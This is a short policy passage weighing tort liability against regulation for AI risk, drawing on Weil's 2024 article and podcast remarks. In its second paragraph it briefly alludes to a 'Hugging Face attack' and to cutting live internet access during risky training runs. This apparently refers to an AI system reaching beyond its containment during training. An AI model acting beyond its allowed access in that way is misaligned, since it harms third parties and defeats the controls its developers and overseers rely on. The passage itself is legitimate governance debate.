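Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, replies that liability directly addresses the main problem, that developers impose risks on other people. On the AXRP podcast, he added that officials do not yet know what would make advanced AI safe, and that liability leaves the companies, which have most of the expertise, to find out. He accepts a role for regulation if the law expressly preserves the right to sue.

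His argument is strongest for risks that nobody yet knows how to prevent. A regulator cannot order a developer to use a training method that does not exist, but a developer facing possible damages might look for one. The argument is weaker when a precaution is already known. After the Hugging Face attack, officials could have required every developer to cut live internet access during risky training runs, without waiting for a jury to decide whether OpenAI should have done so.
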